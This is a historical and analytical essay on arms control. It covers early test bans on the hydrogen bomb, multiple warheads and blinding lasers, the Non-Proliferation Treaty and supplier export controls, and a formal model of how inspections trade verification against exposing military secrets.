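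The comprehensive test ban goes further than the fallout treaty because it restricts what a state can build, since a state can hardly be confident in a new type of hydrogen bomb without test explosions. Weapons of older designs remain usable, and the nuclear powers have kept thousands of them. These states stopped testing only once they thought they could manage without it, 27 to 33 years after the fallout treaty, when their tests were hurting almost no one outside their borders.

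## Agreeing before the first test: the hydrogen bomb, multiple warheads and blinding lasers

All these limits on testing came after the tests had begun. In 1949 two American scientists proposed an agreement on the hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build, to be reached before anyone tested one.

### Why the first test matters

The case for stopping before the first test is that a test ban could keep both sides from having a bomb they trusted, without any inspectors. Other countries can detect the explosion of a very large bomb from far away, and designers cannot be sure that such a bomb works until they have exploded one. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported that no experiment "short of actual test" would add much confidence in a design.

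After a successful test, a country can build copies in secret, so any later agreement has to cover stored bombs. That requires the kind of inspection that the 1946 talks failed to arrange. A later agreement is also less equal. In the arms-race game, two states that have not tested are at CC, and a ban would keep them there. Once the leader has the weapon, a ban on testing leaves the laggard at CD.

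The argument is weaker for weapons that work without a test. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having exploded one of that design.

### Fermi and Rabi's pledge

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, urged his colleagues to stay ahead by working intensively on the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The commission consulted its advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, which met on 29 and 30 October.

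The idea was to use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, another form that ignites more easily. Deuterium was cheap and a designer could keep adding it, so the explosion was limited only by the size of bomb an aircraft or ship could carry. The advisers expected one bomb to devastate hundreds of square miles. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

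None of the eight advisers present supported such an effort, but they disagreed about what to do instead. Six wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally and hoped others would follow its example. They thought it would be much better if nobody showed that such a bomb could work, at least until world opinion changed. They also thought American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built one anyway.

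The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite all nations to join a pledge not to develop or build the bomb. They thought other countries could very probably detect a violation once it led to a test. But the pledge also covered laboratory work, which other countries would have no way to detect.

McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, proposed a narrower version in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He argued that the two governments could have limited a ban to thermonuclear explosions large enough to send debris across borders, leaving both free to continue theoretical work. He admitted that the details were partly based on hindsight.

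### Truman's decision

Three of the five commissioners sided with the advisers. Truman then referred the question to Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, commission chairman Lilienthal, and Acheson, who was now secretary of state. Acheson could not see why American restraint would make the Soviets hold back, and Bundy concedes that Oppenheimer and his allies never gave a solid reason.

The three men met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when everyone nodded, he said there was no choice.

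Nobody had presented Truman with the option of a mutual ban. Bundy found no record of anyone asking Fermi or Rabi to develop their idea, and no evidence that Acheson ever studied it. Bundy partly blames secrecy. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate began, and even George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. The advisers had recommended declassifying enough about the Super for the government to explain publicly why it did not want to build it.

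### Bush's attempt to stop the test

In early 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a promising design for a hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg 2002) reprints testimony by Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that until that spring it had been extremely questionable whether such a bomb would work. Bradbury said that the advisory committee, still under Oppenheimer, then became at least as enthusiastic as his laboratory. Opposition to the bomb had weakened well before there was any proof that the design worked.

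Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, still wanted to prevent the test. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May he suggested the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same. Such an agreement would need no inspection, and the Americans would find out whether the Soviets kept their word.

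Bush took his case to Acheson. In a September report, the panel, which Oppenheimer chaired, argued that a successful test would prove to the Soviets that the bomb was possible and make them work harder on it. Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor, objected that the Soviets could use a test ban to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that the United States could always detect a Soviet test from abroad. Acheson rejected the proposal, and the defense secretary, Robert Lovett, suggested destroying the papers about it.

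The test took place on 1 November 1952 and released the energy of 10 megatons of TNT. At about 80 tons, the device was too heavy to use as a weapon, and officials had expected to need another 18 months to put a usable one in the stockpile. An aircraft could carry the type of bomb tested in Castle Bravo in 1954.

On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. It yielded a few hundred kilotons, less than the largest American fission bomb. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb comparable to the American design on 22 November 1955.

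### Was there an opportunity?

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York compared what happened with what might have happened if the United States had followed its advisers until the Soviet test of August 1953 and then hurried to build a hydrogen bomb.

| | First American test of a true hydrogen bomb | First Soviet test of one |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
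| Worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| Most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, the two countries would have tested within months of each other. The United States would still have had more atomic bombs and more capacity to produce them. York thought the Soviets would probably have taken longer without the American test, because it showed them that a much better design existed. He also suggested that they might have learned about the design from the test's fallout, but they probably lacked the equipment.

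York's dates are educated guesses that he made before Soviet archives opened. They give good reason to think that waiting would have been safe. But York thought the chance of avoiding the bomb altogether was much less than even, and it depended on Eisenhower and Khrushchev reaching a deal after they came to power.

The United States and the Soviet Union had both studied the hydrogen bomb for years and made it a high priority at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. Bundy found no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated. Bradbury told the 1954 Oppenheimer hearing that any group of people who knew how much energy fusion could release would explore it.

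This evidence counts heavily against the six advisers who relied on setting an example, but less against a test ban, because research could have continued under one. It is harder to judge whether Stalin would have given up testing. He had reason to consider it, since a ban would have stopped a richer rival from getting further ahead without requiring inspectors in his country. But he had refused to give up the atomic bomb, and Bundy doubted that he would have accepted a ban promptly.

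The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 partly supports Nitze's warning, because the Soviets ended it with tests they had prepared while it was in force. By York's estimates, the United States could have recovered from similar cheating in the early 1950s. The advisers who opposed the Super also supported "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion makes a fission explosion more efficient. Defining a ban would have been a problem, because it had to distinguish boosted bombs from bombs like the Soviet one of August 1953.

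The United States would have lost little by making an offer in 1949, but nobody made one. The offer probably would have failed while Stalin lived, but Truman would at least have learned the Soviet answer, and a refusal would have made his decision easier to defend.

### Missiles with several warheads

In the late 1960s, American critics made much the same argument about MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), a new system that let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target.

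Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles and that it takes two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its silo. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys about 50. If every missile has three, the attacker can destroy all 100 of its rival's missiles by firing 67 of its own, with 33 left over. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis, a problem that *The Purposes of Arms Control* calls the "use them or lose them" dilemma.

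The United States first flight-tested these missiles on 16 August 1968. Four days later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and President Johnson called off the arms talks he had been about to announce. The talks began only in November 1969.

By then Senator Edward Brooke and about 40 colleagues were calling for a halt to the tests. Radar could track a flight test, but satellites could count missile silos and not the warheads on each missile. If the tests continued until the missiles were ready, any later limit would be much harder to check. Supporters of the program answered that the United States needed extra warheads to overwhelm the missile defences around Moscow. They also pointed out that the Soviets were testing a missile with three warheads, though it could not aim them separately.

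In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons, but the American program went ahead. The two governments exchanged proposals that month:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on the ground | Yes | No |

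The American proposal would have left the United States with more than a year and a half of test results and the Soviet Union with none. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviets catch up on tests, and it relied on a production ban that nobody could check. Neither government seems to have tried hard to find a compromise, and the first American MIRVs entered service a few months later.

The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles limited launchers but not MIRVs. A treaty signed the same day restricted missile defences to a few sites, which removed the main official reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and began deploying them in the mid-1970s. Its missiles were larger, and some eventually carried ten warheads. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would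 be like.

The timing argument fits multiple warheads better than it fits the hydrogen bomb, because the American and Soviet governments were at least willing to discuss a limit. The best time for a test ban was before August 1968, when neither side had any test results to protect. But the American armed forces already wanted the missiles, and the Soviets might have insisted on developing their own.

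### Blinding lasers

On 13 October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban covers using and transferring the weapons but not making or keeping them. No army had used such weapons in battle on any scale, but they were close to entering service. A Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army had cancelled a rifle-mounted one days before the agreement.

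Scharre and Lamberth judged in 2022 that the ban had worked remarkably well. They argue that early bans can be easier because an army does not have to give up a weapon it already relies on and has few officers whose careers depend on it. That was largely true of blinding lasers in 1995. The American program was small, and cancelling it left no gap in the country's defences.

But armies could also easily do without blinding lasers. An army that wants to disable a soldier can shoot him, or dazzle him with a laser that causes no lasting damage. The ban permits dazzlers and does not cover accidental blinding by lasers used for legitimate purposes such as measuring distance. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is not obvious why blinding someone is worse than killing him. The sense that it was worse helped the ban anyway, because governments had little military reason to resist it.

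Whether a ban succeeds depends more on the weapon's military value than on how early the ban is proposed. Armies could easily do without expanding bullets, and the ban on them has mostly held even though it came after they were in use. Proposals to stop the hydrogen bomb came early but failed because both superpowers expected the weapon to be extremely important. Early timing probably made the laser ban quicker to negotiate and easier to accept. Any further effect is hard to judge because no government has had a strong reason to break the ban.

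### The balloon ban

The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons came even earlier in a weapon's development. Balloons drifted with the wind, so crews could not be sure of hitting a target. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, argued that this made them indiscriminate then, but that a more accurate version might shorten wars. He proposed limiting the ban to five years, and the other governments agreed.

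The ban lapsed because governments had been willing to give up bombing only while it was useless. By the time they renewed the ban in 1907, several powers thought they might want to bomb, and did not join. A loophole was not the cause, since the ban also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", which could have included aeroplanes. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman forces in Libya.

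Scharre and Lamberth argue that the delegates of 1899 foresaw which weapons would cause trouble but misjudged how they would develop, and did not realise how hard it would be to defend against air attack. They recommend that early bans focus on what a weapon is meant to do, as the laser ban does, because technical details change. That advice helps with drafting, but it would not have saved the balloon ban, whose wording was broad enough.

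### Too early or too late

Before a weapon is demonstrated, no one can be sure it will ever work, so officials have more pressing things to do and the public has little to object to. Governments may also refuse to give up something that could turn out to be valuable. A demonstration makes both the weapon's danger and its usefulness easier to see. By then, laboratories and armed services have programs to defend, and a country that is behind wants to catch up before it agrees to stop.

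With the hydrogen bomb, those interests formed before the test. When Bush made his suggestion in May 1952, a design already existed and the test was scheduled. The time for an agreement had started to run out in the spring of 1951, when scientists became confident that the bomb would work. Outsiders had no way of knowing about that confidence.

People can see a weapon's danger without a demonstration. Doctors knew from accidents and experiments what lasers did to eyes, so campaigners could describe the injury before any army had inflicted it on a large scale. The advisers of 1949 could also describe what a hydrogen bomb would do, and their estimate of its power was about right. But their report was secret, and most of it stayed secret until 1974.

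## When a newcomer's test unites the states that already have the weapon

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to stop developing hydrogen bombs or missiles with several warheads, but in the 1960s they did agree to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries. Rivals want to catch up when a leader demonstrates a new weapon, but when a newcomer demonstrates it, the states that already have it have nothing to copy. Each of them also loses part of its advantage over everyone else, so even enemies have a common interest in keeping the next country out.

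A newcomer's test can unite the states that already have the weapon and also start a regional arms race, because neighbours without the weapon see the newcomer as ahead of them.

### Efforts before China's test

In the 1950s both superpowers abandoned secrecy and shared nuclear technology with allies such as France and China, as Colgan and Miller describe in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). Soon afterwards they jointly created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957. The agency applies *safeguards*, which are inspections and accounting intended to reveal whether a country is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

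Ireland, which had no bomb, campaigned at the United Nations for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution asking nuclear states not to hand over their weapons and other states not to acquire any. The 1963 test ban was another step toward that goal. By 1964 the superpowers shared an interest in such a treaty, and the outline of one was in place.

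### The American review of 1964–65

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, becoming the fifth nuclear power. American officials had expected the test but disagreed about how to respond. Some experienced diplomats thought giving the bomb to friendly countries was most prudent, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009), and one plan would have put European crews on nuclear-armed ships. The National Security Archive reports that the Pentagon and parts of the State Department were interested in nuclear support for countries in South Asia.

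President Johnson asked the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, led by former deputy defense secretary Roswell Gilpatric, to study the problem. Its members disagreed at first but were unanimous by January 1965. They wrote that the Chinese test had strengthened a belief that nuclear weapons were "a distinguishing mark of a world leader" and "feasible even with modest industrial resources". In terms of the earlier illustration, the test had raised both the worth of a bomb and the apparent chance of building one.

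The committee thought India and Japan were under the most pressure to respond. It considered letting them build bombs to balance China's but decided that Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and then Germany.

It therefore recommended a treaty open to as many countries as possible, with strong pressure on the countries most likely to build a bomb to join. The United States could offer India a promise to act if another country attacked it with nuclear weapons, help with prestigious scientific projects, and support for a larger role at the UN. If India built a bomb anyway, the United States would reconsider its aid. The committee also guessed that the Soviet Union would cooperate, because more and more of its neighbours might acquire nuclear weapons.

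The Chinese test clearly influenced the committee's advice, since the committee named it as a reason for urgency. That advice is less clearly linked to American policy. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report quotes a memorandum in which McGeorge Bundy told Johnson that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had "real doubts" about it. Bundy expected Johnson to reserve his position, and the White House kept the report out of public discussion. The historian Francis Gavin nevertheless credits the committee with helping to transform American policy and preparing the way for the treaty. The test probably made an existing idea urgent, because the treaty resembled the Irish proposal of 1961.

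### The treaty of 1968

Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. The Soviet Union objected to the plan for European crews because it might bring West Germany closer to a bomb. Johnson let the plan lapse, and in August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. Each gave up the option of arming its allies in return for the other doing the same.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its main terms are:

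- States that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons but may not help others to get them.
- All other members must not acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards.
- Members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and should help one another to do so.
- All members must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, with no deadline.

The cut-off date allowed China to join the treaty and keep its bombs, though both China and France stayed out until 1992. The treaty was therefore aimed at countries that might build the bomb next, and did nothing about China, whose test had alarmed Washington.

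Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the superpowers colluded to coerce some states into compliance, but could do so only because most others complied willingly. Diplomatic records cast some doubt on Stafford and Trager's reading of the treaty as a trade of civilian nuclear help for restraint. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, cites earlier research that found no shared understanding during the negotiations that the help was given in exchange for restraint.

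For the first few years the United States did little to get other countries to join. In 1969 President Nixon ordered officials not to press any country to ratify. O'Mahoney adds that Nixon and Kissinger secretly advised Japan against ratifying, because they wanted China to remain unsure whether Japan might build a bomb.

### India's test and the nuclear suppliers

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. The test surprised Washington, partly because American intelligence had not been looking for signs that it was coming, as the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) recounts. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold to India and that ran with heavy water from the United States. The test showed exporters that their own sales could help a buyer make a nuclear explosive.

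Any exporter that tightened its rules alone risked losing business to the others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose suppliers A and B can each offer a plant that would let a customer build a bomb. The sale is worth 4 units to the winner, and the customer's bomb does 3 units of harm to each supplier. If both bid, each has an even chance of winning.

| | B refuses to sell | B offers to sell |
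|---|---|---|
| **A refuses to sell** | A 0, B 0 | A −3, B 1 |
| **A offers to sell** | A 1, B −3 | A −1, B −1 |

A and B each gain by offering, whatever the other does. Both therefore offer and end up at −1, although both would prefer that neither did. An agreement helps only if it includes every supplier that could make the sale.

France was the supplier the United States most needed to bring in. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join a suppliers' agreement without France. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes months of secret talks in which French officials worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear "haves". Kissinger, the secretary of state, persuaded them to join by promising that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings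 confidential and leave existing contracts alone.

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London in April 1975 and agreed on export guidelines by the end of the year. A "trigger list" named the equipment and materials that they would export only under IAEA safeguards. They also promised to limit sales of technology for enrichment, which concentrates the kind of uranium that bombs need, and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The guidelines had no legal force and became public only in February 1978. They did not require a customer to put all its nuclear plants under safeguards, because France objected.

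The proposal that led to this group, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, predated India's test, although the group is often described as a response to it. On 25 March 1974, almost two months before the test, an American government committee proposed talks with other suppliers about enrichment and reprocessing. An older exporters' committee already had a list of equipment that required safeguards. After the test, Kissinger approved the talks and took up the matter himself, so the test's main effect was to get senior officials to act on the American committee's proposal.

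India's test had a clearer effect on the treaty. Five days afterwards Kissinger ordered a review of American policy towards it, and the order cited the test. O'Mahoney shows that the United States and Canada then used nuclear supplies to push reluctant countries to ratify:

- Canada made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification, and both countries ratified in 1975.
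- American officials let Japan worry that its nuclear supplies depended on ratification and withdrew their earlier secret advice. Japan ratified in 1976.

The test also helped the treaty's opponents. In Italy and Japan, they argued that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were plainly failing, so their countries should keep the option of building a bomb. Without pressure from the exporters, the test might have delayed ratification.

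### Iraq's gas and the Australia Group

Chemical exporters responded similarly when United Nations investigators found in 1984 that gas had been used against Iran. According to the Australia Group's *Background Paper*, several governments began requiring export licences for ingredients for chemical weapons that April. They were responding to a clear violation of the Geneva Protocol and to strong evidence that Iraq had bought much of its material from the international chemical industry.

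The licensing rules differed from country to country, and buyers tried to get around them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. The Australia Group's *History* puts current membership at 42 countries and the European Union. Members also license exports of certain germs and of equipment for making chemical and biological weapons. They refuse a licence only if they have a particular concern that the goods could be used for weapons.

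The link to Iraq is the best documented of the three, because the first controls followed the UN finding within weeks and targeted the trade that had supplied Iraq. But the members had in common industries that might be helping to make gas, not chemical weapons of their own. Many founding members had none, and the Soviet Union, which had a very large stock, did not take part.

Iraq continued to use gas until the war ended in 1988, so the controls came too late to stop the program that had prompted them. The group says that nobody can measure its effectiveness in absolute terms, but that it closed off some sources and forced some buyers to use less efficient methods. It adds that higher costs may have led others to give up. These claims are modest and plausible.

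### Pakistan and North Korea

Exporters could make a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but they could not stop a determined government. Pakistan had begun a weapons program in 1972, after losing a war to India. American officials predicted that Pakistan would react to India's test, and the National Security Archive reports that Pakistan had an active program by the mid-1970s. The test therefore sped up a program that already existed.

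The trigger list did not cover dual-use goods. In 1978 and 1979, British officials discovered that the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment work, was trying to buy electrical inverters for enrichment machines. The suppliers had stopped meeting in 1978 because they disagreed about what to do next. They met again only after the Gulf War of 1990–91 revealed how advanced Iraq's nuclear program was. Pakistan tested its own weapons in May 1998, two weeks after India tested again.

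North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, secretly extracted plutonium, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. United Nations sanctions have not made it disarm. In June 2026 it called its nuclear status "irreversible" (AFP, *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'*, 2026). In August, South Korea's defence minister estimated that the North had 80 to 120 nuclear weapons, shortly after President Trump put the number at 57 (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026).

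The minister also repeated that South Korea has no plan to build nuclear weapons. South Korea had at least as much reason as Pakistan to imitate a hostile neighbour, and far more money. But it is allied with the United States, and a weapons programme would expose its nuclear power plants and export trade to sanctions.

### The forecasts and the nine nuclear states

The Gilpatric committee feared that six countries might follow China in building the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel did, but Japan, Egypt and Germany did not. Asterisk reports that the CIA listed ten possible new nuclear powers after India's test, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to build weapons.

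Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), explains the slowdown by how well the great powers could restrain suppliers. She expects them to do this best when there is only one great power and worst when there are several. With two, success depends on how bitter their rivalry is. Her counts of new nuclear states fit the theory:

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | Per decade |
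|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, bitter rivals | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–90 | Two, on better terms | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 0.4 |

Three periods are too few to settle the matter. The countries with the strongest motives and the best laboratories probably built their bombs first, so the rate might have fallen even without controls. American-Soviet relations were also very bad in the early 1980s. Gheorghe deliberately leaves aside why states want the bomb, including whether an ally already protects them.

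The forecasts are also a poor baseline because governments acted on them. The Gilpatric committee predicted that each new nuclear state would prompt others to build the bomb, and it did so to persuade President Johnson to prevent this. The safest conclusion is that the controls made a bomb hard enough to get that they discouraged states that were ambivalent about having one.

Gheorghe predicts more nuclear states as power becomes divided among several countries. No new one has appeared since North Korea, but the cooperation she thinks is necessary has weakened. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a nuclear arms race among the United States, China and Russia.

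### An unequal order

Critics object that these arrangements let strong states keep weapons and technology that they deny to everyone else. The treaty gives five states special status because of when they first tested. The superpowers had more warheads when the Cold War ended than when they signed the treaty. In January 2026 the nine nuclear states still had about 12,187 warheads, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate reported in Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). The suppliers eventually required customers to put all their nuclear plants under safeguards, but in 2008 they exempted India, whose test had helped prompt the group's creation.

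Countries outside the Australia Group, many of which have already given up chemical and biological weapons by treaty, make a related complaint. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* reports that they argue export controls conflict with a promise of the fullest possible scientific exchange. The group's members answer that the controls serve the same purpose as the treaties.

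Defenders of the nuclear rules reply that countries without the bomb also benefit when their neighbours do not have it. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* describes the spread of nuclear weapons as many Prisoner's Dilemmas between local rivals, who are both better off if neither builds a bomb. Kissinger made a similar point in 1974 when he said that any new nuclear state would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States.

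The behaviour of countries without the bomb supports this reply. Ireland promoted the treaty before the superpowers took it up. In 1967 Latin American governments agreed to keep their region free of nuclear weapons, and all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. Argentina and Brazil, the two with the most advanced nuclear programs, took until 1994.

A country can gain from its neighbours' restraint and still resent the five recognised nuclear states for accepting none. The argument that it gains is also less persuasive to a member that nuclear states have attacked. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without agreement in May 2026, for the third time in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons.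 Iran refused, and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Many other members were worried about the IAEA's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. But a government deciding whether to build a bomb could also notice that North Korea, which left the treaty and has one, has not been attacked.

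## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Any government that admits inspectors has to consider what an enemy could do with the information the inspectors gather, whether or not IAEA inspections helped the countries that attacked Iran's nuclear sites.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this worry about exposing secrets is the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and two rivals that both armed less could often keep the same balance of power for less money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain the lack of such deals, they argue, because a state can end that fear by letting its rival inspect it. They therefore ask why states so rarely allow inspections.

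### The condition for a deal without inspections

In their model, state A watches state B, which might arm. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or a buildup of its own. B can pay to try to build a weapon. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, A may or may not detect it, and B can try again.

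Under a deal, A gives B a better share for as long as it does not catch B arming. If B admits no inspectors, A has to rely on spies, satellites and other means of its own. A deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The terms are:

- **δ**: how much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with the same payoff now, between 0 and 1.
- **λ**: the chance that one period's attempt produces the weapon.
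- **τ**: the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- **S**: the surplus, or what the two states together save by avoiding arming and conflict.
- **k**: what one attempt costs B.
- **W**: what B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon.
- **V**: what B would get if A caught it and ended the deal.

The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. A can reward B with at most the whole surplus, and it withdraws the reward if B's attempt succeeds or A detects a failed one. The right side is B's temptation to cheat, the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of trying.

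Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05 and S is 1. If W − V is 4, the temptation is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.33, and A needs a detection chance of about 0.28 to deter B. If a demonstration then shows that the weapon is worth more in war, raising W − V to 8, the temptation rises to 0.71 and A needs a detection chance of about 0.72.

| Illustration | λ | W − V | S | Lowest τ that allows a deal |
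|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a demonstration | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| The weapon proves more valuable | 0.1 | 8 | 1 | 0.72 |
| The weapon proves easier to build | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 |
| The weapon proves more valuable, and an arms race more costly | 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 0.31 |

In the last row, the demonstration also convinces both states that a race would be terrible, so they gain more by avoiding one. This offsets most of the extra temptation.

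The formula also suggests why a limit on numbers can be easier to check than a ban. One hidden bomb matters much less if each side may keep a hundred, so W − V is smaller.

In this illustration, even certain detection would not be enough once W − V exceeded about 10.5. Coe and Vaynman avoid this result by assuming periods so short that B can make little progress before A reacts, which is more realistic for battleships than for cyber weapons.

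### What inspectors might see

If A's own monitoring is too weak, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing except whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation. But an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

That knowledge makes a conflict more attractive to A. B may then do better to shut the inspectors out and start arming before A acts. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet a further condition:

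1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W_A is what A could expect from a conflict after seeing inside B, and 1/(1 − δ) is the value of everything in dispute over all periods. The left side is what A and B could each get by breaking the deal, plus the value of the current period. If the total is more than there is to share, no offer can satisfy both.

W_A grows as inspectors see more, so monitoring has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If B can safely allow a detection chance of up to 0.5, a deal is possible in the first row of the table, where A needs 0.28, but not in the second, where A needs 0.72. A more valuable weapon also lowers the upper limit, because W appears in this condition too.

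How much inspectors learn by accident depends on what else is nearby. Checking a ban on producing bomb material requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly. Checking a ban on turning that material into bombs is harder, because this is small-scale work that could be done at many military bases, disguised as tests of ordinary explosives. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors broad access to reactors and enrichment plants but not to the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. In response to critics of that gap, Coe and Vaynman argue that closing it might have made the deal too dangerous for Iran to accept.

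### Warships, aircraft and armies between the wars

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report a new one long before it was ready to fight. Britain's Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary". Spies could miss that a ship was slightly over the weight limit, but such a small violation mattered little.

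The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription had trained men it could call up quickly. Inspectors could have checked such limits. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1918, and Britain and France thought the supervision had worked.

Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have discovered how weak its forces were. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise. American officials worried that inspections would show Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

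Secrecy was the obstacle in both cases, but the American worry fits the model better than the British one. In the model, a rival uses what it learns to fight or to arm, whereas Britain was mainly afraid of losing a friend's confidence.

Coe and Vaynman found little support in the British and American records for an alternative explanation, that governments limited warships because they considered them offensive weapons. Delegates argued about which weapons were offensive, but each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

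### Iraq after the Gulf War

After the Gulf War of 1990–91, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to confirm that it had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American intelligence could not have done this alone. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the war, and it hid most of its biological program afterwards until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction concerned places connected with Saddam's safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting him. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam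 and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide. In the model, a state that fears attack keeps inspectors out whether or not it is arming, so a refusal is weak evidence of arming.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have opened up fully to inspectors and there would have been no war. The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors. The claim about the war is much less certain, because Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, and a government trying to remove Saddam might not have been satisfied with proof that he had disarmed.

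### Satellites and the agreements of 1972

The American and Soviet governments understood from the start of the Cold War that inspections could reveal secrets, and this problem affected the talks over the Baruch Plan. In 1951 the CIA judged that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected Eisenhower's proposal that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air, because it regarded the flights as spying.

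Sputnik's unopposed flights two years later made it easier for governments to accept reconnaissance satellites, which could photograph missile sites without anyone's permission and without entering a building.

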